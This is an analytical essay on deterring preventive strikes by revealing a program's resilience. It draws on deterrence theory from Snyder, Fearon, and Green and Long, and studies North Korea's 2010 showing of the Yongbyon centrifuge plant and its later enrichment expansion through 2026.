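# Revealing Resilience to Deter Strikes: From North Korea's Yongbyon Centrifuge Plant to National AI Programs

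## How showing that an attack would fail can prevent it

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade an adversary that it is better off not acting. Under the definition in *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, the adversary may believe that it would lose too much even if it succeeded, or that it would probably fail. The first approach, threatening to retaliate, gets more attention, but the second matters most to a government with a valuable program that a rival might want to destroy early.

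A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The target might be a plant for enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for bombs) or a group of data centers that train AI models. A government that fears such a strike can bury the program, build a second copy, spread it over many places or get ready to rebuild it quickly. These measures help the program survive or recover from an attack, but they can prevent one only if the attacker knows about them beforehand and believes they would work.

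So the government has to decide how much to show. North Korea may have been making this choice when it let visiting American scientists see a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in November 2010, though its officials gave other reasons.

### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense*, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) set out to combine those two ideas in one theory. Two years earlier, in a short monograph, he had distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to harm the attacker in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail.

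Snyder was thinking about Soviet armies in Europe. By denial he meant having the forces to stop an invader from taking territory, and by punishment he meant nuclear retaliation. Aihito Yamashita compares the two in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker may doubt that it will come, because the punisher would invite retaliation in turn. The damage is also hard to estimate in advance. Denial threatens less damage, but the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance and can roughly estimate the damage it would do.

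Snyder conceded that nobody can draw "an absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders. Putting a plant under a mountain lowers the chance that bombs reach it and forces the attacker to risk more aircraft.

He draws a clearer line between defense, which reduces what the enemy can do, and deterrence, which affects what the enemy intends to do. A concrete roof over a centrifuge hall is a defense, but it deters only an attacker who knows about it, so the owner can easily have defense without deterrence.

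Denial works a little differently when the target is a program rather than territory. The owner does not have to shoot down any aircraft, because even an attack that hits every targeted building fails if the work continues elsewhere or restarts within months.

Governments often open a site to outsiders to reassure them that a program is harmless, rather than to show that an attack would fail. Showing that an attack would fail can deter even a rival who thinks the program is dangerous. These two aims conflict. For example, a second enrichment plant is strong evidence that bombing the first would be pointless, but weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

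Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that when a technology is closely integrated into a country's military and economy, proving compliance with an agreement can expose other capabilities to spies. A government trying to prove that an attack would fail faces a greater risk, because the people it needs to convince are the ones who would choose the targets.

### Where resilience comes from

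Resilience is a program's ability to keep going or recover after an attack. It has four sources: hardening, redundancy, dispersal and fast rebuilding.

Hardening means protecting a site so that it survives a hit, for instance by burying it. An attacker can know where the site is and still be unable to destroy it, at least until someone builds a bomb that can. Redundancy means having more than one site or copy that can do the same job. It helps most when the attacker can't find or reach the spare.

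Dispersal spreads a program over many places so that no single attack reaches all of it. A dispersed program isn't necessarily redundant. If ten workshops each make a different part, losing one could stop the whole production line. Fast rebuilding depends on things that bombs don't easily destroy, such as trained engineers, designs, stocks of parts and suppliers willing to deliver again.

The test for all of these is what would remain after an attack. Albert Wohlstetter (1959) applied that test to American nuclear forces in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and the editor who introduced a reprint summarized it as "what we would have left."

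### The attacker's decision

Yamashita reproduces a formula from the political scientist Alexander George, by which deterrence is likely to succeed when

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the deterring side retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage it risks and B is the benefit it hopes for. That suits punishment well enough. It suits a resilient program less well, since a strike can fail without anyone retaliating. What the attacker buys with a preventive strike is time, so a simpler rule will do. Strike if

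expected years of delay × value of a year of delay > cost of the strike

The cost covers lost aircraft, diplomatic damage and whatever retaliation the attacker expects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year of delay to the owner's program is worth 10 to the attacker and a strike costs 30. If the plant the attacker can see is the only one, destroying it delays the program by 5 years, worth 50, for a net gain of 20. If the owner has a hidden second plant, the same strike delays the program by only 1 year, worth 10, for a net loss of 20. The attacker doesn't know whether a hidden plant exists but estimates the probability as q. The expected delay is then 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q years, and the expected net gain is 20 − 40q.

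| Attacker's estimate that a second plant exists | Expected delay (years) | Expected gain from striking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | +20 |
| 30% | 3.8 | +8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.6 | −4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | −20 |

The break-even chance is 50 percent. I find the useful part of this to be how little the owner has to prove.

An attacker who initially sees a 30 percent chance that an attack would fail will strike. The owner can prevent the strike by raising that estimate above 50 percent, without having to make the attacker certain of failure.

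In the rule, the threat of punishment raises the expected cost of a strike. If the attacker is sure there is only one plant, the owner would have to raise that cost from 30 to above 50 to deter a strike by threat alone.

A demonstration can also raise the value the attacker places on each year of delay, which makes a strike more attractive. Suppose it persuades the attacker that there is a 60 percent chance of a second plant, but also that the program is further along than it had thought, so that a year of delay is now worth 15. The 2.6 years of delay the attacker expects from a strike are then worth 39, and it strikes. To be deterred, it would now have to put the chance of a second plant above 75 percent, a higher break-even point than before. Revealing a second plant when it is only half-built can also backfire, because the attacker learns that the window in which an attack can succeed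 is closing.

An attacker's estimate would come mostly from how good it thinks intelligence agencies and inspectors are at finding things. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, put this into an index, P(t) − D(t), where P is a country's ability to evade detection and D is the international community's ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50 to represent the view that detectors are currently ahead. The scores are abstract, and the index is an aid to thinking rather than a forecast.

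In their scenarios, AI raises P smoothly, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis such as the 1991 discovery of Iraq's large clandestine program. If they are right about the direction, attackers will become less sure that they have found everything. That protects a country with a hidden plant, but it also protects a country without one and makes its bluff easier to keep up.

### Why rivals doubt the claim

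Whether or not a government has a hidden plant, it wants the attacker to believe that one probably exists, so simply announcing a second plant achieves little.

James Fearon gave the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational governments ever fight, given that war is wasteful. In his example, two states divide $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if each side is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

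Fearon argues that rival governments can't simply settle disagreements about their relative strength by sharing information, because each holds private information and has an incentive to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge, or hide its strength to keep a military advantage.

He then shows, in a simple bargaining model, that when one state can announce anything without penalty, the listener makes the same demand whatever it hears, setting aside cases where it picks its demands at random. If one statement did soften the demand, every speaker would make it, true or not, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

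The plant example works the same way. The attacker starts out believing there is a 30 percent chance that the country has a second plant. If countries would claim to have a second plant whether or not they had one, the claim doesn't change this estimate, and the strike goes ahead. But if 90 percent of countries with a second plant would put on a demonstration that only 20 percent of countries without one could manage, an attacker who sees it should raise its estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 percent. A strike would then lose about 6.

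The result depends entirely on the gap between 90 and 20. In Fearon's terms, a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might discourage a weaker state from sending it. Building weapons, mobilizing troops and signing alliances can all qualify. He warns that some costly signals persuade because they create a real risk of war.

Rivals also have good reason to suspect a bluff, since strategists publicly recommend bluffing. Thomas Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that the United States hint at capabilities that don't yet exist, or may never exist, to undermine an enemy's confidence. He also wants Americans to be skeptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that look too good to be true. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but if everyone follows them, honest claims are less likely to be believed.

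Mahnken argues that a country with a record of hiding capabilities and then unveiling them can gain a reputation for having more in reserve. By that reasoning, a government with two plants that no foreign agency has found can unveil one and give its rivals reason to suspect the other exists, without having to show it.

### Why proof is costly

Proof is more persuasive than a claim, but it can also show the attacker where to strike. Suppose the owner in the example gives foreigners a tour of its second plant. The attacker's estimate rises to 100 percent, and a strike on the first plant alone would lose the attacker 20. But the attacker now knows where both plants are. If hitting both costs 40 and stops the program for 5 years, the attacker gains 10, so the owner would have been safer leaving the attacker 60 percent sure.

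Fearon describes a similar problem in the months before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japanese leaders knew how good their army had become and had far better intelligence than the Russians. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely. Fearon admits that theorists had not yet fully worked out the logic of concealing capabilities, so the case illustrates the problem more than it proves a theory.

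### When states reveal what they could hide

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long took up that question. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, begin from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically answer a nuclear attack by destroying all life, and then keeps it secret, so that it deters nobody. (Mahnken points out that the real Soviet Union built an automatic retaliation system of its own, Perimetr, and failed to disclose it for some time.)

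They study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy understands them. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but if the enemy learns of a technique for disabling its missiles through a flaw in their electronics, it can fix the flaw. Such a technique has no deterrent effect if its owner keeps it secret. The enemy may dismiss a mere claim to have it, and a demonstration lets the enemy start on a countermeasure.

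Most scholars had concluded that states would nearly always keep clandestine military capabilities hidden. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that revealing a capability can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is (whether the state has another way to do the same job) and how quickly and easily the adversary could respond. States should be most willing to reveal a capability that they can replace and the adversary can't soon counter, and least willing to reveal one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long described the remaining combinations as more mixed.

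Green and Long write about exploiting an enemy's weakness, but their two questions also apply to protecting a plant. A government can reveal the depth of a tunnel with little risk if its rival would need years to build a bomb that reaches it. Revealing the address of its only spare plant is riskier, because the rival's planners can add it to a target list in an afternoon.

Their main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States tracked them well and had few other sources of comparable warning that a major war was coming. It kept this ability secret because it expected the Soviets to find a fix easily if they learned of it. Then the spy John Walker and his ring revealed the secret. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where their own forces could protect them, and the United States needed years to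 recover part of its ability to track them.

By the 1980s, American officials had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they knew. Chiefs of Naval Operations began discussing the capability openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb.

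The change in American behavior fits the theory well. It is harder to say whether the openness changed Soviet behavior. Long thinks it was fairly effective, but the case is better evidence about why a state reveals information than about whether the audience gives up. The Walker episode supports the fear that leads states to keep secrets, since the Soviets adapted once they knew.

Green and Long's shorter examples support the same conclusion with less evidence. According to East German intelligence sources, an American program called CANOPY WING was meant to disrupt Soviet command systems, and Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration did reveal that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. It had other ways of listening,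 and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

Others have contested the argument most directly on timing. Long doubts the value of revealing in a crisis, because the adversary may back down, fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and return two years later, unless the revealing side has locked in some political gain. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use a formal model to show that a state might still reveal in a crisis when it wants a substitute for military action, when it wants to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or when it needs to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A government that expects to be bombed next week may care little about how its rival could use the information a year later.

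James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, accepts most of the argument but objects to treating concealment and disclosure as an either/or choice. A navy can show that it can hit ships at long range while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long had themselves recommended something similar in 2017. They cite the American stealth aircraft of the 1980s. The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked and allegedly fed them false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The owner of a hidden plant could likewise display the plant's product without revealing its location, though a suspicious rival may decide that the product came from the plant it already knew about.

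Holmes also thinks Green and Long understate how much secrecy harms military performance, since crews who can't practice with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly. He wants them to apply the theory to the present, including the newer submarine forces of China and North Korea. A separate exchange in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) concerns the risks of technological diffusion.

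For a government trying to show that an attack would be futile, Holmes's most important point is that deterrence depends on the adversary's belief. He borrows Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the adversary's belief in both, so if belief is zero, there is no deterrence. Belief can also follow appearances. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they kept their better missiles inside the hull. It is similarly hard to judge a facility inside a mountain from satellite photographs, because a tunnel entrance looks much the same whether it leads to a finished plant or an empty cavern.

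## North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, shown to Americans in 2010

Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear complex. Nuclear bombs usually use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A small reactor at Yongbyon makes plutonium, but through most of the 2000s North Korean officials denied enriching any uranium. On November 12, 2010, engineers at Yongbyon led three visitors from Stanford University to a window above two halls full of centrifuges.

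The visitors were John W. Lewis, Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Most of what the public knows about the day comes from Hecker. Eight days later he published *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010), which distinguishes between what he saw, what his hosts told him and what he couldn't check.

### What the visitors saw and what they only heard

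Hecker had asked to see the enrichment technology that North Korea had announced to the UN Security Council in September 2009. His hosts first showed the group a pit where they were building a small light-water reactor, a type that suits electricity generation and runs on low-enriched uranium. The group then drove to the plant that had once made fuel for the plutonium reactor. Hecker later worked out that he had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was still a fuel rod workshop.

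He had expected a few small cascades, which are groups of centrifuges piped together so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. Instead he saw more than a thousand machines, in three lines of pairs running the length of each hall. He guessed they were each about 20 centimeters across and 1.8 meters tall. The control room had flat-screen monitors and would "fit into any modern American processing facility," he wrote. The other control rooms he had seen at Yongbyon looked decades old.

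The chief process engineer gave figures only under persistent questioning. He said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, and an average enrichment of 3.5 percent, for the new reactor. He refused to give the machines' dimensions but said the rotors contained iron, which led Hecker to conclude that the machines were probably P-2 centrifuges. The P-2 spins faster than the aluminum P-1, and Pakistan had copied both designs from Europe. The hosts said construction had started in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit, with only North Korean parts.

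Hecker couldn't confirm that any of the centrifuges were running. When he asked, his hosts said emphatically that they were, but they hurried the group past the screens before he could make sense of the figures on them. He would say only that the claim was "not inconsistent with what we saw." The hosts also claimed to be making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, but didn't let him see where. He doubted that North Korea had made all the centrifuge parts itself.

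The process engineer told the visitors as they went in that the engineers would rather have kept the plant secret than show it to them. Hecker, in an article for the American Physical Society, quoted him as adding that "our superiors told us to do so."

### What the plant could produce

A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that molecules with the heavier uranium-238 drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Separative work measures how much of this sorting a plant does. For a plant that turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the standard formula is

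separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The lowercase letters p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either one, so the total increases the more the plant separates them. If the masses are in kilograms, the result is in the units the engineer used.

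He had told Hecker that the waste held 0.27 percent uranium-235. Natural uranium has about 0.71 percent. With those values, a kilogram of 3.5 percent reactor fuel takes about 4.6 units of separative work, so 8,000 units a year would make about 1.7 tonnes. Hecker estimated up to 2 tonnes, which he thought matched the small reactor's needs. A kilogram of 90 percent bomb-grade uranium takes about 202 units, so the same capacity would yield just under 40 kilograms a year, which is also Hecker's figure.

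The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a weapon. By that measure, the plant could have supplied one or two bombs a year if engineers rearranged its cascades. When Hecker raised that possibility, the senior official at Yongbyon said that anyone could see from the control room that the cascades were set up for reactor fuel, and that people could think what they wanted.

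All of this depends on one spoken figure, 8,000 units, but it is plausible, working out to 4 units per machine. Years later, the arms control organization VERTIC studied centrifuge photographs that North Korea had published. *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, VERTIC's paper, found that the machines looked like the ones Hecker had described and assumed between 3.7 and 4.7 units each.

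### Why one plant pointed to another

The construction dates were the visitors' best evidence that North Korea had worked on centrifuges elsewhere. An American technical team and IAEA inspectors had access to Yongbyon until April 2009, so the centrifuges must have been installed after that. If the hosts were telling the truth, North Korea had installed 2,000 centrifuges in an empty building in 19 months. Iran had needed about 20 years to reach roughly 4,000 units of working capacity, half of what the North Koreans claimed.

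Hecker (2010), in *What I Found in North Korea*, called the official timetable "not credible." American intelligence agencies agreed, judging in 2011 that North Korea could not have built and started the plant in under 20 months without extensive earlier work or outside help (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, 2013). North Korean engineers must have practiced somewhere that nobody outside the country could identify.

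Hecker also concluded that if analysts could miss a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, they would have a harder time finding one at a site they had no reason to watch. The plant had a new blue roof about 120 meters long and stood in the middle of a complex that foreign analysts had watched for decades, but satellites could not photograph the machines inside. North Korea had many other places to put such a plant. *Prospect for the North Korean Nuclear Issue* (Niksch, 2011) cites South Korean and American intelligence officials who said the North had several thousand underground military facilities.

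Hecker concluded from this that North Korea was highly likely to have a parallel plant able to make bomb-grade uranium. Glyn Davies, the American ambassador to the IAEA, told its board in December 2010 that North Korea probably had other secret enrichment sites. Bombers could easily have wrecked the unprotected hall at Yongbyon, but if Hecker and Davies were right, enrichment would have continued elsewhere.

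This argument shows that Yongbyon was not North Korea's first enrichment site, but it doesn't show whether Yongbyon was the only one left, which an attacker would need to know. Hecker's own accounts differ on this. In *What I Found in North Korea*, dated December 9, he thought it most likely that North Korea had built the equipment elsewhere, run it there for years and then moved it to Yongbyon. Eleven days later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hecker (2010) wrote that the North Koreans had probably proved their cascades at a secret site and then duplicated them at Yongbyon. If they moved the machines, the old site might have been empty and a strike on Yongbyon would have destroyed most of what they had, but if they duplicated them, much of their equipment would have survived elsewhere.

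The size of any hidden plant also matters. Hecker and Carlin (2012), in *North Korea in 2011*, were convinced that another facility existed, but thought it might have run just one full cascade of about 340 centrifuges before the move to Yongbyon. At 4 units each, those centrifuges could produce about 7 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb every three to four years. An attacker might gladly accept that remaining capacity if it could eliminate the larger plant. The intelligence agencies saw a "clear prospect" of other enrichment-related facilities but disagreed on whether any of them worked at production scale.

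North Korea's ability to rebuild is also uncertain. The trained engineers could probably have started again, but Hecker doubted that the country could make the special steel, ring magnets and bearings that centrifuges need. It had to buy them abroad through front companies. So a strike combined with a tighter embargo could have delayed the program longer than a strike alone.

Even with these doubts, North Korea's uranium program was much harder to destroy by bombing than its plutonium program. All of its plutonium came from one reactor and one reprocessing plant, both at known sites in Yongbyon, so an attacker who hit them would have known what the strike had achieved. Centrifuges, by contrast, fit into ordinary-looking buildings. In *Return trip to North Korea*, slides for a talk on November 23, 2010, Hecker (2010) noted that once North Korea had shown it could build such a plant, it "could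 duplicate anywhere."

### Earlier claims that nobody believed

North Korea had tried secrecy first. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told First Deputy Foreign Minister Kang Sok Ju that Washington had evidence of a secret enrichment program. Kelly left believing Kang had admitted it. *Did North Korea Cheat?* (Harrison 2005) gives the North Korean version, as told by Foreign Minister Paek Nam Sun. By this account, Kang said his country was "entitled" to such a program, or to "an even more powerful one," to deter a pre-emptive American attack. He also claimed the right to neither confirm nor deny the details, as the United States does with its own nuclear weapons.

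That remark is the closest North Korean officials came to linking enrichment with preventing an attack, and it concerns deterrence by punishment. Uranium would provide weapons that would frighten the United States. Kang wasn't suggesting that the program could survive being bombed.

North Korea soon moved from ambiguity to denial. In April 2004, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan said the country had no enrichment program of any kind, though a colleague claimed a few months later that it was entitled to one for peaceful purposes. Officials repeated the denial on all six of Hecker's earlier trips.

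This policy served North Korea's leaders badly if they wanted the Americans to fear a large hidden program. In 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building a plant that could supply two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 American intelligence officials had high confidence that North Korea had bought equipment for such a plant, but only moderate confidence that the program still existed. Harrison argued that the Bush administration had exaggerated the evidence from the start, and that North Korea might have a small pilot program or none.

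North Korea then changed its story, announcing in June 2009 that it would start enriching uranium and telling the Security Council in September that its experiments had succeeded. Hecker took this as an admission that the program was older than officials claimed. But in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises*, Hecker (2010) still believed that the country had never developed enrichment on an industrial scale. As late as October 2010, the analysts David Albright and Paul Brannan thought that North Korea could build at least a pilot plant but doubted that it was building a plant with 3,000 centrifuges.

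The tour changed these estimates in a few hours. A Foreign Ministry official reminded the visitors that North Korea had announced its plans the year before and that "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker." Fearon's argument about costless statements applies here. Any government could have sent the letter to the Security Council, but filling two halls with modern centrifuges took years of secret work, and a government that hadn't done that work would have struggled to fake the result. Even if every machine was idle that day, North Korea had still obtained or made them.

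North Korea also chose its audience well. Hecker could recognize what he saw, had no reason to flatter his hosts, and was sure to brief officials in Washington. They had used him this way before. In January 2004, months after the American invasion of Iraq, they let him hold nearly half a pound of plutonium in a sealed glass jar to convince him that they had what they called a deterrent.

### Why North Korea showed it

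The North Korean hosts told the visitors that the centrifuge plant was meant to help produce electricity. In 1994 the United States had promised North Korea two large light-water reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production, but the reactors never arrived. A senior official at Yongbyon said the country had therefore decided to build its own reactor and make its own fuel.

Hecker took this seriously because North Korea had been trying to get light-water reactors since 1985, the plant was about the right size for the one under construction, and it would be odd to make secret bomb material in a bright-roofed building that inspectors knew and invite foreigners in. But generating electricity didn't explain why the work had started so long before there was a reactor to fuel. Hecker thought the earlier program had been mainly military, or at best meant for both purposes. By 2013 North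 Korea itself said that the plant could make weapons material.

The evidence for a bargaining motive is better. Sanger (2010), reporting the visit in the *New York Times*, described a "calculated revelation" that might be a negotiating ploy or might mean that North Korea planned to speed up its weapons program. Within weeks North Korea was offering to let international monitors into the plant. In February 2012 it agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon under IAEA inspection, though the deal collapsed when North Korea tried to launch a satellite in April. It could not have bargained with a plant that officially didn't exist. American officials saw that the revelation could help North Korea bargain and played the news down, saying that they wanted to avoid being drawn into long talks without disarmament.

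Hecker noticed another diplomatic advantage to revealing the plant. Until then, denuclearization had mostly meant closing the plutonium facilities, which had little civilian value. North Korea could plausibly claim that the centrifuge plant was making reactor fuel, so the plant would be easier to defend in negotiations. Revealing it in effect redefined what North Korea might have to give up.

Domestic prestige probably also played a part. Kim Jong Il was ill and was preparing his son to succeed him, and the new reactor was supposed to start up in 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Kim Il Sung's birth. Niksch argues that the nuclear programs helped Kim Jong Il keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. This motive better explains why North Korea built the plant than why it showed the plant to Americans, since its own media could have announced the achievement.

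The hosts did not say that they wanted to discourage an attack, and Hecker didn't suggest it. In his slides, he wrote "We really don't know" why North Korea had shown the plant, then offered some guesses. He thought that the hosts might want to head off speculation, since satellites would soon spot the reactor, or to admit to enrichment with a respectable cover story, or to warn Americans not to expect the country's collapse. Neither of Sanger's two interpretations mentions strikes. Hecker did mention a military attack in his trip report, where he told Americans that it was "out of the question."

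The case for that motive is therefore circumstantial. Three years earlier, Israel had bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build, so North Korea had reason to think about air strikes. The jar of plutonium showed that it was willing to use a visiting scientist to send a deterrent message. The demonstration also led American officials to think there were more plants, as a government worried about strikes would want.

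The strongest evidence against the idea that North Korea showed the plant to make an attack look futile is the hosts' claim that they had built everything at Yongbyon from scratch since April 2009. This implied that there was no earlier site and so no reason to expect a second one. A government that wanted to advertise a hidden plant could have hinted at it. Hecker thought North Korean leaders must have known nobody would believe the timetable, so they may have been content to let the Americans infer that another site existed. But he thought the intended message was that North Korea had a second route to bomb fuel, which is a simpler explanation. Making an attack look futile was more likely a useful side effect than the purpose.

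The lack of an attack after the visit doesn't show that the visit deterred one. North Korea already had artillery that could devastate Seoul, and enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, the United States considered striking Yongbyon, and the threat of retaliation helped to restrain it. In late November 2010, less than two weeks after the tour, North Korea shelled a South Korean island, and even then nobody bombed the centrifuges. An attacker already unwilling to risk retaliation doesn't have to consider how long a strike would delay the program. So although the visit is good evidence that a demonstration can change a rival's beliefs, it gives little reason to think that changing them prevents an attack.

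### Hanoi and the second plant

The rest of the program stayed out of public view until 2018, when researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, a later analysis from the institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates the plant's completion to 2003 and estimates that its original hall held 3,936 centrifuges with a capacity of 15,744 separative work units a year. If those centrifuges were running by 2010, the hidden plant had almost twice the capacity of the one Hecker saw, and his inference was right. But 2003 is when North Korea finished the building, and it may have installed the centrifuges later.

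The hidden sites became an issue in February 2019, when Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump refused, and told reporters afterward that Yongbyon was not enough. He confirmed that a second enrichment plant was among his concerns and said he thought the North Koreans had been surprised by how much the Americans knew. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, replied that his side had offered to scrap all plutonium and uranium production at Yongbyon, with American experts watching, and had asked for only some of the sanctions to be lifted.

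The two accounts disagree about how much relief Kim wanted, but the other plants were a problem under either. A rival who believes that production would continue elsewhere has less reason to bomb Yongbyon, but also less reason to grant relief in exchange for its closure, North Korea's best-known concession. Trump's remark also suggests that North Korea had misjudged what was still secret. If American planners already knew about Kangson, it was one more target, and only a site they hadn't found could still make an attack look futile.

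### From guided tours to state photographs

Meanwhile, North Korea expanded the Yongbyon plant, adding a second hall with eight cascades. In September 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and two colleagues reported in *Yongbyon Enrichment Plant* that another extension could raise output by as much as 25 percent.

In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges, without naming the site. It published more in January 2025. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, place the first set at Kangson and the second at Yongbyon. Photographs allowed the government to show its centrifuges publicly without answering a visitor's questions, and to try to keep their location secret.

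On June 3, 2026, state media reported that Kim had visited a new plant, again without saying where. Kim said that capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). Five days later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the interior matched a building at Yongbyon that his agency had been watching. By August the agency had compared the photographs with satellite images from the construction period and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). It did so even though it had had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

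Outside analysts had become better at recognizing these plants because they could compare new sites with Kangson. Construction of the new plant began in December 2024, and by June 2025 Grossi had told his board that its dimensions and features resembled Kangson's. Lewis and Lair found what was probably the same site on commercial satellite images. Its central hall was about 95 meters long and 24 meters wide.

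| Enrichment hall | Completed | How outsiders publicly identified it | Estimated centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, original hall | 2003 | By researchers, in 2018 | 3,936 |
| Yongbyon, hall shown to Hecker | 2010 | By North Korean invitation, in 2010 | 2,000 |
| Yongbyon, new building | 2026 | From satellite images during construction, in 2025 | 4,600 |

The last estimate comes from an expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). The table can only include plants that somebody has found. A government that learned how analysts recognized the new building could put its next plant underground or in a building with a different shape.

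The program is now far larger than the one Hecker described. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), VERTIC estimates total capacity at 90,900 units a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, or 15 bombs by the IAEA's standard of 25 kilograms each. If the original hall still has the capacity the engineer claimed in 2010, destroying it would remove less than a tenth of the total. An attacker would also have to consider retaliation from an arsenal that the Federation of American Scientists put at about 60 warheads in March 2026.

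North Korea keeps expanding sites that foreigners already know about. An annex at Kangson appears to have started operating in January 2026. In mid-September, after Kim had ordered an "exponential" increase in the nuclear stockpile, satellite images showed workers starting on an annex to the Yongbyon building that Hecker had visited (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*).

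## Nuclear forces built to survive a first strike, and how states publicized them

Nuclear-armed states faced North Korea's problem decades earlier. Their bombers and missiles were tempting targets on the ground, and they had to decide how much to tell a rival about what would survive an attack. Unlike a surviving centrifuge plant, which continues to enrich uranium, a surviving missile can destroy a city. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive a first attack and retaliate, therefore deters in both of Snyder's ways, by denial because the attack fails to disarm its owner and by punishment because the owner can strike back.

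### Why a retaliatory force has to survive

In the late 1950s Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed with the many Western writers who assumed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible because each side could destroy the other. He wrote that deterring an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it," so he thought only the weapons that would be left after an attack should count.

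The journalist Richard Rovere argued that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviets had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the ten stood at separate points in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile would need only about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying it to produce those odds.

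Surviving the attack was one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defenses, and destroy targets that might be sheltered. If a bomber had a 70 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, it would clear all five about 17 percent of the time.

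He doubted that dispersal alone could solve the problem. Spreading bombers over more bases forces the attacker to send a bigger raid, which is easier to detect and harder to coordinate. But the defender has to pay for a whole new base, while the attacker needs only one more weapon. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive too. In 1956, about 4 percent of the American force was airborne, including planes without bombs, though many people believed that a third was airborne and ready for combat at any time.

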